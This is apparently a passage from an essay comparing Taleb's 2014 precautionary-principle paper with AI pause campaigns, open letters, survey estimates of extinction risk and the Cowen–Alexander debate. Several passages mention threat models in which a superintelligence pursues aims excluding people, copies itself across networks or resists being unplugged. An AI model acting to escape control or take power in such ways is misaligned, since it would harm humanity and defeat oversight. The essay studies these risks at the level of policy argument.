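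The causes also differ, and can even be opposites. AI stocks may crash because AI falls short of investors' expectations, whereas people who fear a catastrophe expect AI to become extremely capable. Nvidia's stock fell in January 2025 after good news about the technology, when DeepSeek found a cheaper way to build it. Kniazhevich reports that investors in February 2026 feared both that AI would write software well enough to ruin software companies and that it would not earn enough to repay what the technology giants had borrowed to build it.

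Taleb's warnings about AI stocks don't indicate whether he considers AI a threat to humanity. People could agree with all of them whether they expect an AI catastrophe or dismiss the idea as science fiction. Campaigners for a pause in AI development might welcome the crash he predicts, because it would leave AI companies with less money to build more capable systems.

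## How AI safety writers and pause campaigners use the ruin argument

Many people who want to stop or slow AI development agree with Taleb that anyone whose work risks ruin must first show that it is safe, but they seldom cite him. A few AI safety writers borrow his ideas about rare events, while campaign groups and people who write open letters make similar arguments without naming him. Lawyers and environmentalists often rely on precautionary principles older than his. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known supporters of a ban, don't need an argument about small risks, because they think building superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

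### What it takes to apply the 2014 paper to AI

Taleb and colleagues did not discuss AI in the 2014 paper. They mentioned software mainly as an example of good practice, because the internet, Wikipedia and iPhone apps had grown through small changes that people tested in real use. Anyone who applies the paper to AI has to supply the missing argument, which would run roughly as follows:

1. Researchers have grounds to suspect that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people.
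2. Nobody could reverse this harm, and it could spread everywhere because software can copy itself across networks.
3. Nobody can yet show with near-certainty that it won't happen.
4. Developers should therefore stop until they can show this.

A campaigner could also use the survival formula, counting each new generation of AI as another exposure. If every generation carried a 1% risk of ruin, the chance of surviving 20 generations would be about 82%. The risk might also grow as AI becomes more capable. If it doubled with each generation, from 1% in the first to 16% in the fifth, the chance of surviving all five would be about 72%. These figures are invented, but they show how the total risk could become large even if the first few generations looked acceptable.

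Campaigners use the point about repeated risk less than one might expect, because most of them fear a single event, the creation of superintelligence. Repetition doesn't matter for a gamble that people take only once, so their case has to rest on how bad the outcome would be.

The 2014 paper also suggests an answer to people who say that AI's benefits are too great to give up. Supporters of genetically modified crops had argued that the crops would prevent famine. Taleb and his co-authors compared this argument to "urging people to play Russian roulette in order to get out of poverty", and pointed to safer ways of feeding people, such as turning less American corn into fuel. A campaigner could similarly argue that medical research needs programs that predict protein shapes, which don't require superintelligence.

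AI safety writers have adopted Taleb's vocabulary more readily than his rule against risking ruin. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, discusses tail events and black swans in his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. He warns that a few extreme events can account for most of a risk and that past data may contain none of them, so a system with a good record may still be dangerous. Someone could follow all of his advice on analysing risk and designing safer systems and still build more capable AI, whereas the ruin argument would require them to stop.

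### What the open letters demand

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter in March 2023, the first of the three main public appeals. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. They called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories didn't agree to it quickly. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the letter's complaint about an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control", and adds that no pause followed.

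The signatories wanted developers to build powerful AI systems only once people were confident "that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". Systems with greater potential effects would require greater confidence. During the pause, laboratories were supposed to agree on safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard, borrowed from criminal trials, is close to the 2014 paper's "near-certainty". But a "manageable" risk still exists, even if somebody controls it, whereas Taleb and his co-authors want to rule out ruin.

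In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety said in a one-sentence statement that the world should take the danger of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Taleb also ranked pandemics and wars as the top two dangers when he spoke to Ferriss that year. The statement doesn't propose a pause or mention a burden of proof, so people could sign it and keep building AI, as the heads of several leading laboratories did.

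The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, another project of the Future of Life Institute, is closer to Taleb's rule. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

Consensus and near-certainty are different standards. Suppose nine scientists in ten agreed that superintelligence would probably be safe, and each put the chance of disaster at 2%. That would be a broad consensus, but 2% is two hundred times the one-in-ten-thousand risk the 2014 paper uses as its example of a small risk of ruin. The signatories may have wanted scientists to be more certain than that, but the statement gives no figure. The second condition has no counterpart in the 2014 paper. Taleb and his co-authors would not allow a risk of ruin even if voters approved it, and they don't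 ask for a vote on an activity scientists have shown to be safe.

PauseAI, a campaign group that Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, sets the strictest condition for ending a pause. It wants development to resume when "building provably safe AI becomes possible". Proof is a higher standard than near-certainty, and nobody knows how to produce one for a system as complex as a large language model. But PauseAI would ban only the largest and most general models.

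| | What should stop | When it could go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Taleb and colleagues | Actions with a suspected risk of severe global harm | When science shows with near-certainty that they are safe |
| March 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | When people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable |
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | When there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
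| PauseAI | Development of the largest, most general models | When developers can build provably safe AI |

The campaigners also want to intervene earlier than Taleb would. He would restrict release but not research, whereas the open letter of 2023, the 2025 statement and PauseAI aim to stop dangerous systems before anyone builds them. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, describe a rule closer to his. They say precaution calls for "positive proof of safety before real-world deployment" and complain that companies such as OpenAI have released products without having to prove anything.

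Some supporters of this rule say that critics must first show that AI could be dangerous in principle, and then each company must show that its own system is safe. They compare this to nuclear weapons, arguing that physicists had made a theoretical case for the danger before anyone tested a bomb, so the people building one should already have had to show that they could prevent an accident. The 2014 paper's rule also applies only where there is a suspicion of harm, so critics of AI must establish that before the burden of proof passes to developers.

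PauseAI wants a worldwide pause because a pause in one country might only hand the lead to a less cooperative developer elsewhere. It does not endorse proposals to put all advanced AI development into one international organisation, which it says would create "a single point of failure". Taleb and his co-authors reason similarly when they recommend barriers that keep a failure local and warn against concentrating risk in one place.

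### Small probabilities and very large harms

Some writers argue for caution by weighing the size of a possible disaster against its probability. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) says that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks experts who should know better have neglected this rule in recent debates about AI.

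Price's rule can be written as a limit on expected harm, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. Someone who is willing to ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills one person is accepting an expected harm of 0.001 deaths. An event that would kill eight billion people has an expected harm that low only if its probability is no more than one in eight trillion. Few people who doubt that AI is dangerous would claim to be that certain.

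This argument resembles Taleb's, but it treats the harm from a catastrophe as finite, not infinite. A risk can therefore be small enough to ignore, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. This makes Price's rule easier to defend, but the rule would not support banning everything that carries a remote chance of disaster.

The Future of Life Institute used similar reasoning some years before it organised the pause letter. In 2017 it drew up a set of principles with AI researchers, including a "Risks Principle" that efforts to prevent catastrophic risks from AI should be "commensurate with their expected impact". It later asked six AI researchers and philosophers about this principle for an article, which began with the point that the probability of such a catastrophe is not zero. But the principle calls only for planning for such a risk, and the amount of planning depends on the probability.

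*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an "ultra-minimal" argument for worrying about AI safety. It argues that humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, since nothing rules it out in principle. Even a 1% chance of developing it within a decade would then be a credible near-term risk, because humanity might not survive it. The post concludes that the risk deserves urgent investigation and spending on precautions, a much weaker demand than a ban.

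The post also distinguishes two easily confused reasons for dismissing AI risk. Some people believe the danger is negligible, and evidence about AI could change their minds. Others accept that the danger isn't negligible but still think people should ignore it. Taleb's ruin argument is aimed at this second group, whose disagreement is about how to make decisions.

Uncertainty about the risk tends to strengthen this kind of argument. Suppose optimists put the risk at zero and pessimists put it at 10%. Someone who thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right should put the risk at 5%. Even someone who gives the pessimists only a 1% chance of being right should still put it at 0.1%.

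Taleb and his co-authors used a version of this argument against people who cite the unreliability of climate models as a reason to do nothing. If a model is unreliable, the outcome could be much better or much worse than it predicts, and the worse outcomes include ruin. Patterson's summary, quoted on The Tim Ferriss Show (2023), is that uncertainty is "a reason for precaution rather than just throwing caution to the wind". PauseAI makes the same point about AI in an undated flyer. It concedes that some notable experts disagree about the danger, but says that ignoring the others' warnings would be "stunningly reckless".

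### Two aeroplanes

In Taleb's aeroplane analogy, passengers won't fly with a pilot of uncertain skill. In an earlier version, in *Throw Out the Probability Models*, Taleb (2012) described a pilot who announces that his map is faulty. Taleb says passengers get off the plane rather than stay on the grounds that nothing better is available. He was attacking economists who kept using bad models of risk because they had no good ones.

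The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave campaigners a different plane analogy in a *New York Times* essay of March 2023. They asked readers to imagine that half the engineers who built an aeroplane said it had a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. They argued that AI companies were racing to put all of humanity on such a plane.

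The analogies support different arguments. Taleb gives no probability, because he wants to show that the airline has to prove its pilot competent. Harari, Harris and Raskin give a probability of 10%, which is high enough that an ordinary comparison of risks and benefits would rule out flying, without a special theory of ruin. Hardly any journey is worth a one-in-ten chance of death. Unlike Taleb's, their analogy therefore depends on the figure being roughly right.

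The 10% comes from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. AI Impacts sent the survey to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 answered at least part of it. Respondents to one question estimated the probability that people's inability to control future advanced AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 10%.

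Only 162 people answered that question, though the essay implied more than 700 did. Other respondents received a broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general, and their median answer was 5%. The broader risk can't be smaller than the narrower one, but different people answered the two questions, so the gap may be due to chance or to the wording. Many more people answered a third question, about how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be. About 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction.

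AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. "Half the engineers" is therefore at the top of the range, but the analogy doesn't misrepresent the survey badly, because the same warning from 38% of a plane's engineers would be almost as alarming.

A more serious weakness is that the respondents had less evidence than aircraft engineers do. An engineer can consult test results and records of earlier crashes, while the researchers had to make judgements about systems that nobody had built. Most of them hadn't worked on the largest AI models either. Calling them the plane's engineers makes their estimates sound better founded than they are. Taleb's passenger would reply that poor estimates of the risk are no reason to board.

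Druzin and colleagues also use the 10% figure, but they attribute it to the wrong people. They cite another survey from 2022, in which more than a third of researchers who work on language agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and then write that "these respondents" put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher. Those odds came from the AI Impacts survey. The language researchers had only said whether they agreed with the statement about nuclear-level catastrophe.

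Taleb's plane analogy explains who should supply the proof, but it can't show that AI is the kind of risk that calls for such proof. Passengers already know that planes can crash, whereas the two sides disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity. A plane crash also kills the people on board but doesn't make other planes crash, so it would be a local exposure in the 2014 paper's terms.

### Precautionary principles that are not Taleb's

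International declarations included precautionary principles long before Taleb wrote about precaution. Ministers from Europe and North America adopted one in the Bergen Declaration of 1990, which said that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Rio Declaration used almost the same sentence two years later but limited it to "cost-effective measures". In January 1998 a meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, wrote a stronger version. It covers any threat of harm to human health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity "rather than the public".

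Someone who demands that AI companies prove their products safe may therefore be using an idea from Wingspread that predates the 2014 paper by 16 years. Taleb and his co-authors added a test for when the principle applies and a much stricter rule for cases that pass it. For example, the Wingspread version applies to a factory that pollutes one river, but theirs would leave that factory to ordinary risk management.

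David Kyler, director of the Center for a Sustainable Coast, an environmental group in Georgia, applied the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle to AI in an August 2026 article for *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution*. He wanted precaution to cover surveillance, autonomous weapons, AI's energy use and renegade AI systems, and he directed readers to a petition asking Congress to pause AI. Most of these harms are serious but recoverable, so the 2014 paper's version of the principle would not apply to them.

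Kyler also writes that the European Union has applied the precautionary principle to AI through its AI Act and its AI Liability Directive. The directive never became law, because the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Maciej Kuziemski, a policy researcher, started from the Rio version of the precautionary principle in an article in the Gulf Times. He noted that forecasts of AI's effects ranged from minor disruption of the job market to human extinction, and argued that governments couldn't wait for science to settle the matter. He sounds like Taleb when he says that a lack of evidence of harm is not "evidence of lack of harm". He wanted governments to make companies explain how their algorithms reach decisions and to give poorer countries a larger say, but he didn't ask anyone to stop building AI.

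Druzin and colleagues make the most detailed legal argument. They say that experts disagree about the probability of extinction from AI but generally accept that it isn't zero. They argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law, so governments may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Human rights law also obliges states to protect life. They conclude that these rules together require governments to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

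They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires, so courts might not accept the second step. Their conclusion is also less strict than Taleb's rule, because a government could meet a duty to reduce the risk by licensing and inspecting AI companies, without waiting for near-certainty that AI is safe. The duty falls on states, whereas the 2014 paper puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the dangerous activity.

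Druzin and colleagues find that existing laws hardly address extinction. The EU's AI Act comes closest in one respect, because it requires that people be able to shut down certain AI systems safely. Taleb assumed something similar when he told Walker that people can turn off a computer. Druzin and colleagues think it is debatable whether such measures would work in practice, and part of their article addresses the question "Why can't we just unplug it?"

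Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, doubts that the precautionary principle helps with AI. It points out that most versions of the principle require a minimum of scientific knowledge about a danger, and that experts may disagree too much about AI to meet that requirement. It also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls the principle "hopelessly vague" and "incoherent" because regulation can do harm too. Restricting AI could delay new vaccines, for example.

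Taleb and his co-authors replied in the 2014 paper that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. A delayed vaccine is a finite loss, and by their reasoning, avoiding a finite loss never justifies risking extinction. People who rely on the Rio or Wingspread version can't give this reply, because those versions also cover finite harms. Sunstein's objection is therefore more damaging to Kyler and Kuziemski than to someone who uses Taleb's version. The complaint about missing knowledge applies to both, since a campaigner who cites Taleb must still show that the danger of ruin is real.

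### The co-authors of the 2014 paper

Taleb wrote *The Precautionary Principle* with Rupert Read, the complex-systems researcher Yaneer Bar-Yam, Joseph Norman, who worked with Bar-Yam, and the mathematician Raphael Douady. Writing it did not commit any of them to a view on AI, and Taleb himself sees no reason to stop AI research. It is unconfirmed whether Bar-Yam, Norman or Douady would apply the paper to AI, or whether any of Taleb's four collaborators signed the open letters.

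Read has written more about precaution in general, and his version would cover AI more easily than Taleb's. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, he calls the assumption that people should adopt new technology by default "hubristic and dangerous". He also argues that societies should avoid creating situations in which they would need the precautionary principle. On that view, a poorly understood technology is a problem even before anyone has described how it could cause a disaster.

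However, Read was writing about the climate, and two of his conditions make it hard to predict what he would say about AI. He wants science to indicate a real possibility of disaster, not merely a logical one. He also says that detailed models are unnecessary when the possible benefit is "relatively small" and the possible harm has no clear limit. He thinks this describes burning fossil fuels, but many people who worry about AI believe its benefits could be enormous.

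### Why Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the ruin argument

Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, and Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that companies cannot precisely choose the aims of the AI systems they train. A superintelligence would probably have aims that leave no place for people, and would be capable enough to achieve them. They also argue that if the first attempt failed, humanity would not get a second.

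The last point closely resembles Taleb's idea of ruin, but the argument requires only that disaster be likely, not that ruin be infinitely bad. If p is the probability of disaster, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours going ahead when the benefit of success is more than p/(1 − p) times the loss. That threshold is just over a hundredth of the loss when p is 1%, but nine times the loss when p is 90%, and it is hard to imagine a benefit nine times as good as human extinction is bad.

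Yudkowsky has also been wary of arguments from very small probabilities. In 2007 he invented the term "Pascal's mugging" for a case in which a stranger demands money and threatens to harm an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number is large enough, multiplying it by the tiny probability that the threat is real seems to show that the victim should pay. Treating some harms as infinite makes the problem worse, because any probability above zero would be enough to justify paying. Yudkowsky avoids the problem when he argues about AI because he doesn't think the probability of disaster is small.

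The policy that he and Soares propose has a similar aim to the October 2025 statement but goes much further on enforcement. According to The Spectator, they want an international treaty to stop all work on AI that could produce superintelligence, and Soares thinks states should be ready to back it with military force. The treaty would fit the 2014 paper by Taleb and his co-authors, which recommends removing the source of a threat. But military action would go against the paper's warning that active measures against one danger can create another, because an attack on a country's data centres could start a war.

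People who find the book only partly convincing may still rely on an argument like Taleb's or Price's. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% doesn't expect it, so to support a ban they would have to argue that extinction is so bad that no benefit from AI could justify a 1% risk of it.

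## Is Taleb inconsistent?

Someone who wants a pause in AI development could accuse Taleb of ignoring his own rule. Set out as an argument, the charge is:

1. People who propose an activity suspected of causing systemic, irreversible harm must show that it is safe.
2. There are credible grounds to suspect advanced AI of such harm.
3. Nobody has shown with near-certainty that advanced AI is safe.
4. Taleb's principle therefore requires him to favour precaution on AI.

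Taleb can't reject the burden-of-proof rule, because he helped write it, but he can limit it to the release of a technology, as he did with Walker. This limit is consistent with the 2014 paper, in which Taleb and colleagues ask only that the risks of innovation never extend to "the entire system". An experiment that could escape containment would violate that condition, so the rule would then cover research as well as release.

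Taleb would also struggle to argue that anyone has shown advanced AI to be safe. He and his colleagues say that a change to a whole system needs a very long history before the absence of harm is much evidence of safety. Being 95% confident that the risk of ruin is below one in ten thousand per trial requires about 30,000 trials in a row without ruin. AI companies have released far fewer than 30,000 generations of models, and each generation differs from the one before, so it isn't a repeat of the same trial.

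Some people argue from AI's safety record so far. Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, describes their argument that safety advocates feared models trained with 10^23 arithmetic operations, then models trained with 10^24, and both turned out to be safe. Taleb and his co-authors call this kind of reasoning the Russian roulette fallacy. If ten successive model sizes each carried a 5% risk of disaster, there would still be about a 60% chance that all ten turned out harmless.

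That leaves the claim that the suspicion is credible, and most of the dispute is about this.

### What doubt does to the chance of ruin

Taleb distrusts forecasts more than most people do, but he and his co-authors rejected the idea that unreliable forecasts are a reason to stop worrying about a danger. They did so in the 2014 paper's section on scepticism, which answers people who doubted climate models. People who dismiss the danger of AI often use the same reasoning when they say that forecasts about it are worthless.

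Taleb and colleagues argue that doubt about a model widens the range of possible outcomes without changing the average. The better outcomes can't make up for the worse ones, because nobody recovers from ruin to enjoy the gains.

Suppose a project has an expected gain of 10, a loss of 50 or more would mean ruin, and the forecast could be wrong by up to 40 in either direction. The worst possible result is a loss of 30, so the project is safe. If a sceptic shows that the forecast could be wrong by up to 80, the results range from a loss of 70 to a gain of 90. The average is still 10, but if every result in the range is equally likely, the chance of ruin rises from zero to 12.5%.

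A bigger expected benefit doesn't necessarily make a project safer. Taleb and his co-authors plot the chance of ruin against the expected benefit divided by the uncertainty. On that graph, doubling both the benefit and the uncertainty leaves the chance of ruin unchanged.

They add that doubt matters much more in fat-tailed domains. In a thin-tailed domain, it might raise the probability of ruin from 10^−40 to 10^−30, which is ten billion times higher but still negligible. Widening the spread of a bell curve by about 16% is enough to do this. In the most fat-tailed case they plot, the same widening would raise a 1% chance of ruin only to about 1.2%, but this adds far more danger in absolute terms. They conclude that people who are more sceptical of models should be more cautious about new techniques. They are less cautious about nature because its long record leaves less uncertainty.

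By this reasoning, nobody can conclude from the unreliability of AI forecasts that AI is safe. The reasoning also applies to Taleb's own prediction about technology. He told Walker that AI would have to go through "so many steps" before it resembled a colony of living things, and the possibility that he is wrong about the number of steps adds to the risk.

However, the effect of extra doubt depends on the expected outcome. In the example, the expected outcome was a gain, so extra doubt could only raise the chance of ruin. Yudkowsky and Soares expect ruin. If the expected outcome is a loss of 60 and the forecast is accurate to within 5, every possible result is ruinous. If the forecast could be wrong by 40, the chance of ruin drops to 62.5%. The same scepticism should therefore make an optimist more worried, but make someone who is sure of doom less sure.

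Uncertainty also can't create a risk of ruin where the mechanism of harm rules one out. For example, not knowing how many people will drown in swimming pools next year doesn't make extinction more likely. If Taleb thinks that something about AI limits the harm it can do, he can accept the whole section on scepticism without applying it to AI.

### Cowen and Alexander on deep uncertainty

In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen and Alexander argued about whether deep uncertainty over AI is a reason for caution. Cowen began the exchange with *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded. He wrote that nobody foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would bring when they were new, and that nobody can foresee what AI will bring. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction,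 is unlikely. He also warned that people who keep arguing about the future talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a working society.

Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He replied that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway. People would face the uncertainty with or without AI, he argued, and might as well get something in return. He also argued that if the United States waited, China might build advanced AI instead. He supported AI safety work and had funded some of it, but he wanted AI development to go ahead.

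Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He summarized Cowen's argument as the claim that the situation is completely uncertain and "therefore, it'll be fine". He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People would not be reassured by having no idea what it would do.

He then considered three ways of making sense of Cowen's argument:

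- Inventions have not killed humanity so far, so the base rate is close to zero. Alexander replied that one could equally count the times a more intelligent human species had replaced an earlier one, which would put the base rate close to 100%.
- There are a hundred possible futures and extinction is one of them, so its probability is 1%. Alexander replied that the futures on such a list aren't equally likely, and that anyone could lower the figure just by thinking of more of them.
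- Nobody has proved that AI will kill everyone, so people should assume it won't. Alexander replied that doctors had reasoned this way early in the COVID-19 outbreak, when no study had yet shown that the virus could pass between people.

He put his own estimate of the risk at 33% and complained that Cowen gave no number. He also claimed that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. The objection he had just made applies to this claim too, because dividing the future into "extinction" and "everything else" and treating the two as equally likely is as arbitrary as dividing it into a hundred equal parts.

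Cowen called Alexander's summary "a gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said it left out his main point, that AI was coming anyway, and the argument about China. He also said that Alexander had ignored Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can attach a probability. He thought people might not be able to make AI much safer until they had seen more of it. Alexander replied, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* notes that by then they were partly arguing about whether Alexander had misread the original post.

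Alexander was right that uncertainty is no evidence of safety, and the 2014 paper supports him. It supports Cowen on a smaller matter. The paper describes its approach as relying on probability theory "without computing probabilities", so Taleb wouldn't need to produce a number to satisfy Alexander. Cowen's historical argument, that people were right to go ahead with fire, would not impress Taleb. He complained to Ferriss that defenders of genetically modified crops told him he would have opposed fire, and he answered that it was "not the same thing".

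Cowen's best point, which Alexander skipped, is that the case for precaution depends on people having a safer alternative, such as traditional crops or another flight. If AI will arrive whatever anyone does, refusing to build it doesn't remove the risk. But the claim that AI will arrive regardless is about politics, and a treaty that worked would make it false.

Cowen later moved further from Taleb's rule. EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports his argument that people who think AI will destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case, which puts the burden of proof on the critics. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying he was never convinced of the danger. Yglesias writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that by September 2026 Cowen was challenging the worriers to make forecasts that people could invest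 in. Yglesias replied that safety advocates had mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia. They could sincerely fear extinction and still give this advice, since a bet on extinction can never pay out.

Taleb gave Walker reasons for thinking that AI wouldn't spread out of control, such as people's ability to shut down a computer. These reasons may be poor, but Taleb didn't make the mistake that Alexander attributed to Cowen, which was to argue that AI is safe because nobody understands it.

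### How much suspicion is enough

The 2014 rule applies to a "suspected" risk, so it needs a minimum standard for what counts as suspected. In a blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman was generally sympathetic to the paper. He liked its attention to correlated risks, such as asteroid impacts and global wars, which strike everyone at once, unlike car crashes. But he was wary of arguments from "the burden of proof" and "scientific near-certainty", because they reminded him of a one-sided bet, in which someone counts only the outcomes that favour their conclusion.

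His readers were harsher. One said that the precautionary principle was originally called Pascal's wager. Another recalled the lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, by people who feared it would create a black hole and destroy the earth. A third wrote that some cranks believe anything might cause anything, and usually nobody can prove them wrong, so a suspicion should have to meet some minimum standard of evidence before the burden of proof shifts.

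Blaise Pascal, a 17th-century mathematician, argued that people should believe in God even if they think his existence very unlikely, because heaven would be an infinite reward. The same reasoning applies to an infinite loss, so someone could use it to forbid anything by describing how that thing might end the world. It could also make building AI compulsory, if someone described how humanity might die out because it failed to build AI in time.

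One of Gelman's readers proposed treating the loss from extinction as finite. If each person's life has a finite value, the reader argued, then all the lives that could be lived before the universe ends also have a finite total value. Extinction would stop that total from growing, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis could handle the loss. This answers the Pascal objection, but it also removes Taleb's reason for an absolute ban.

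Taleb and colleagues rule out some absurd cases. They say that the Loch Ness monster, if it existed, could harm only people at Loch Ness, so nobody needs the principle to deal with it. They also discuss someone who fears that scratching his nose might set off a chain of events that ends life on earth. They answer that the earth has survived trillions of such small disturbances. The collider passes the same test, because cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years.

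These answers cover local harms and things that have already occurred in nature, but not a new technology that people fear, on thin evidence, could do global harm. For that case, Taleb and his co-authors say the essential question is whether global harm is possible. But almost anything is possible in some sense, so the paper has no threshold for how strong a suspicion must be.

Someone could try to derive a threshold for tolerable risk from what the paper accepts in nature. "The Precautionary Principle" acknowledges that mass extinctions happen but treats nature as thin-tailed at the level of the planet. There have been about five major extinctions in 500 million years, or roughly a one in 100 million chance each year. If that level of risk is tolerable, risks well above it might not be.

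Published estimates for AI are far higher. Astral Codex Ten (2023) lists figures ranging from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Yudkowsky, and gives about 30% for the average person working on AI alignment. Alexander collected most of these from people who were already concerned, and they are personal judgements about machines that did not exist. Even so, it is hard to class AI risk with the Loch Ness monster. If Taleb considers the estimates baseless, he needs to explain what is wrong with the reasoning behind them.

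Taleb also seems to have asked for more evidence about AI than about genetically modified crops. In the 2014 paper, he and his co-authors acknowledged that many people struggle to imagine how the crops could cause a catastrophe, but they did not think critics had to describe one in detail. When Walker asked him about AI that improves itself, Taleb wanted to "see if it can do that" first.

Taleb could reply that he asks for evidence of spread, not evidence of harm. Everyone agrees that plants reproduce and that their genes can reach wild relatives, so for crops only the harm is in question. With AI, he doubted the spread. The same standard would then explain both verdicts, and it fits the paper's claim that scientists can find out whether harm would spread without knowing what the harm would be. But this defence makes his position on AI depend on a factual belief about what software can do.

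### Nuclear power: one principle, two verdicts

Taleb and Rupert Read, who wrote the 2014 paper together, disagree about nuclear power. Taleb told Ferriss that he would settle it with Read over a beer. They can disagree without giving up the principle because they differ over whether a nuclear accident would stay local. People who share the principle, including Taleb, can likewise reach different verdicts about AI without contradicting themselves.

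Taleb's reasons for accepting nuclear power are a weaker defense of his consistency. He told Ferriss that a quick test is whether people can insure a risk, in which case it is thin-tailed rather than fat-tailed. This test supports nuclear power less than he suggests, because American law caps the industry's liability for an accident. Another of his reasons is that a thousand small reactors are safer than one enormous one, since an accident at one leaves the others running. Taleb disclosed in the 2014 paper that a nuclear industry association had paid him for lecturing in 2011, after the Fukushima accident.

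AI does worse on both counts. A thousand copies of one model share the same flaws, so they may all fail in the same way at once, and spreading work among them gives little protection. An insurer might cover a company whose chatbot gives bad advice, but no insurer could cover the loss of humanity. If such a loss is possible at all, it is a fat-tailed risk by Taleb's test.

The paper's position on nuclear power also depends on quantity, and Taleb and colleagues say that "direct analysis" should determine how small is small enough. Taleb could take a similar view of AI, accepting today's chatbots while expecting to object to something much more powerful. But he and his colleagues want the analysis done so that threats "never cease to be local", which for AI would mean doing it before anyone builds the more powerful system, rather than waiting to see what that system does.

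### COVID vaccines: waiting, then comparing

Taleb waited until about a billion doses had been given before he accepted the COVID vaccines, which he judged a smaller risk than the disease. He explained to Ferriss why he found that number persuasive.

Some harms take years to appear on average, as cancers did after the bombing of Hiroshima, but a few people fall ill much sooner than the rest. If a vaccine caused a delayed illness and only one person in a million developed it early, a billion doses would produce about 1,000 early cases. With so many people looking for problems, somebody would have noticed those cases.

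The same reasoning could reassure him about some uses of AI. Hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots, and if the chatbots often gave dangerous medical advice, cases would have come to light. But each dose of a vaccine is another trial of the same product, while a more capable AI is a new product, so a billion conversations with an old model are little evidence of what a new one would do if it could act without supervision. Taleb could also let other people take the vaccine first, but letting others go first wouldn't protect anyone from a technology that might harm everyone.

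The comparison of risks doesn't obviously favour AI either. Taleb accepted the vaccine because it countered a disease that was already killing people. To use the same argument for advanced AI, he would have to name the danger that AI counters. Cowen suggests that AI could help with other existential risks, and someone might build a case on that. Under the 2014 paper's reasoning, they would then have to consider whether there is a simpler remedy. Taleb and his co-authors raise this question about golden rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, and point out that people can add vitamins to ordinary food.

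Taleb's advice to act early in the pandemic is harder to reconcile with his remarks on AI. "If you must panic, panic early," he told Ferriss, because governments could have controlled the virus in the first weeks by limiting flights out of Wuhan. Patterson mocked health authorities for wanting to "sit tight and assess", and Taleb agreed with him. A year later, he told Walker, "Once AI starts multiplying, let me know."

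He could reply that the virus was already multiplying when he raised the alarm, and that he would act at the same stage with AI. But he had been working on pandemics since 2007, long before this virus existed. He also praised a Singaporean official for secretly checking arriving passengers' temperatures, so that nobody would take a drug to hide a fever. Checks like these don't require anyone to stop research. He could recommend something similar for AI, such as monitoring for models that copy themselves, without retracting anything he said to Walker.

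### What Taleb would have to say

Taleb would contradict himself only if he believed both that advanced AI could plausibly cause systemic, irreversible harm and that its developers should be allowed to go ahead without showing that it is safe. He has come close to saying the second, at least about research, but he hasn't said that AI could plausibly cause that kind of harm.

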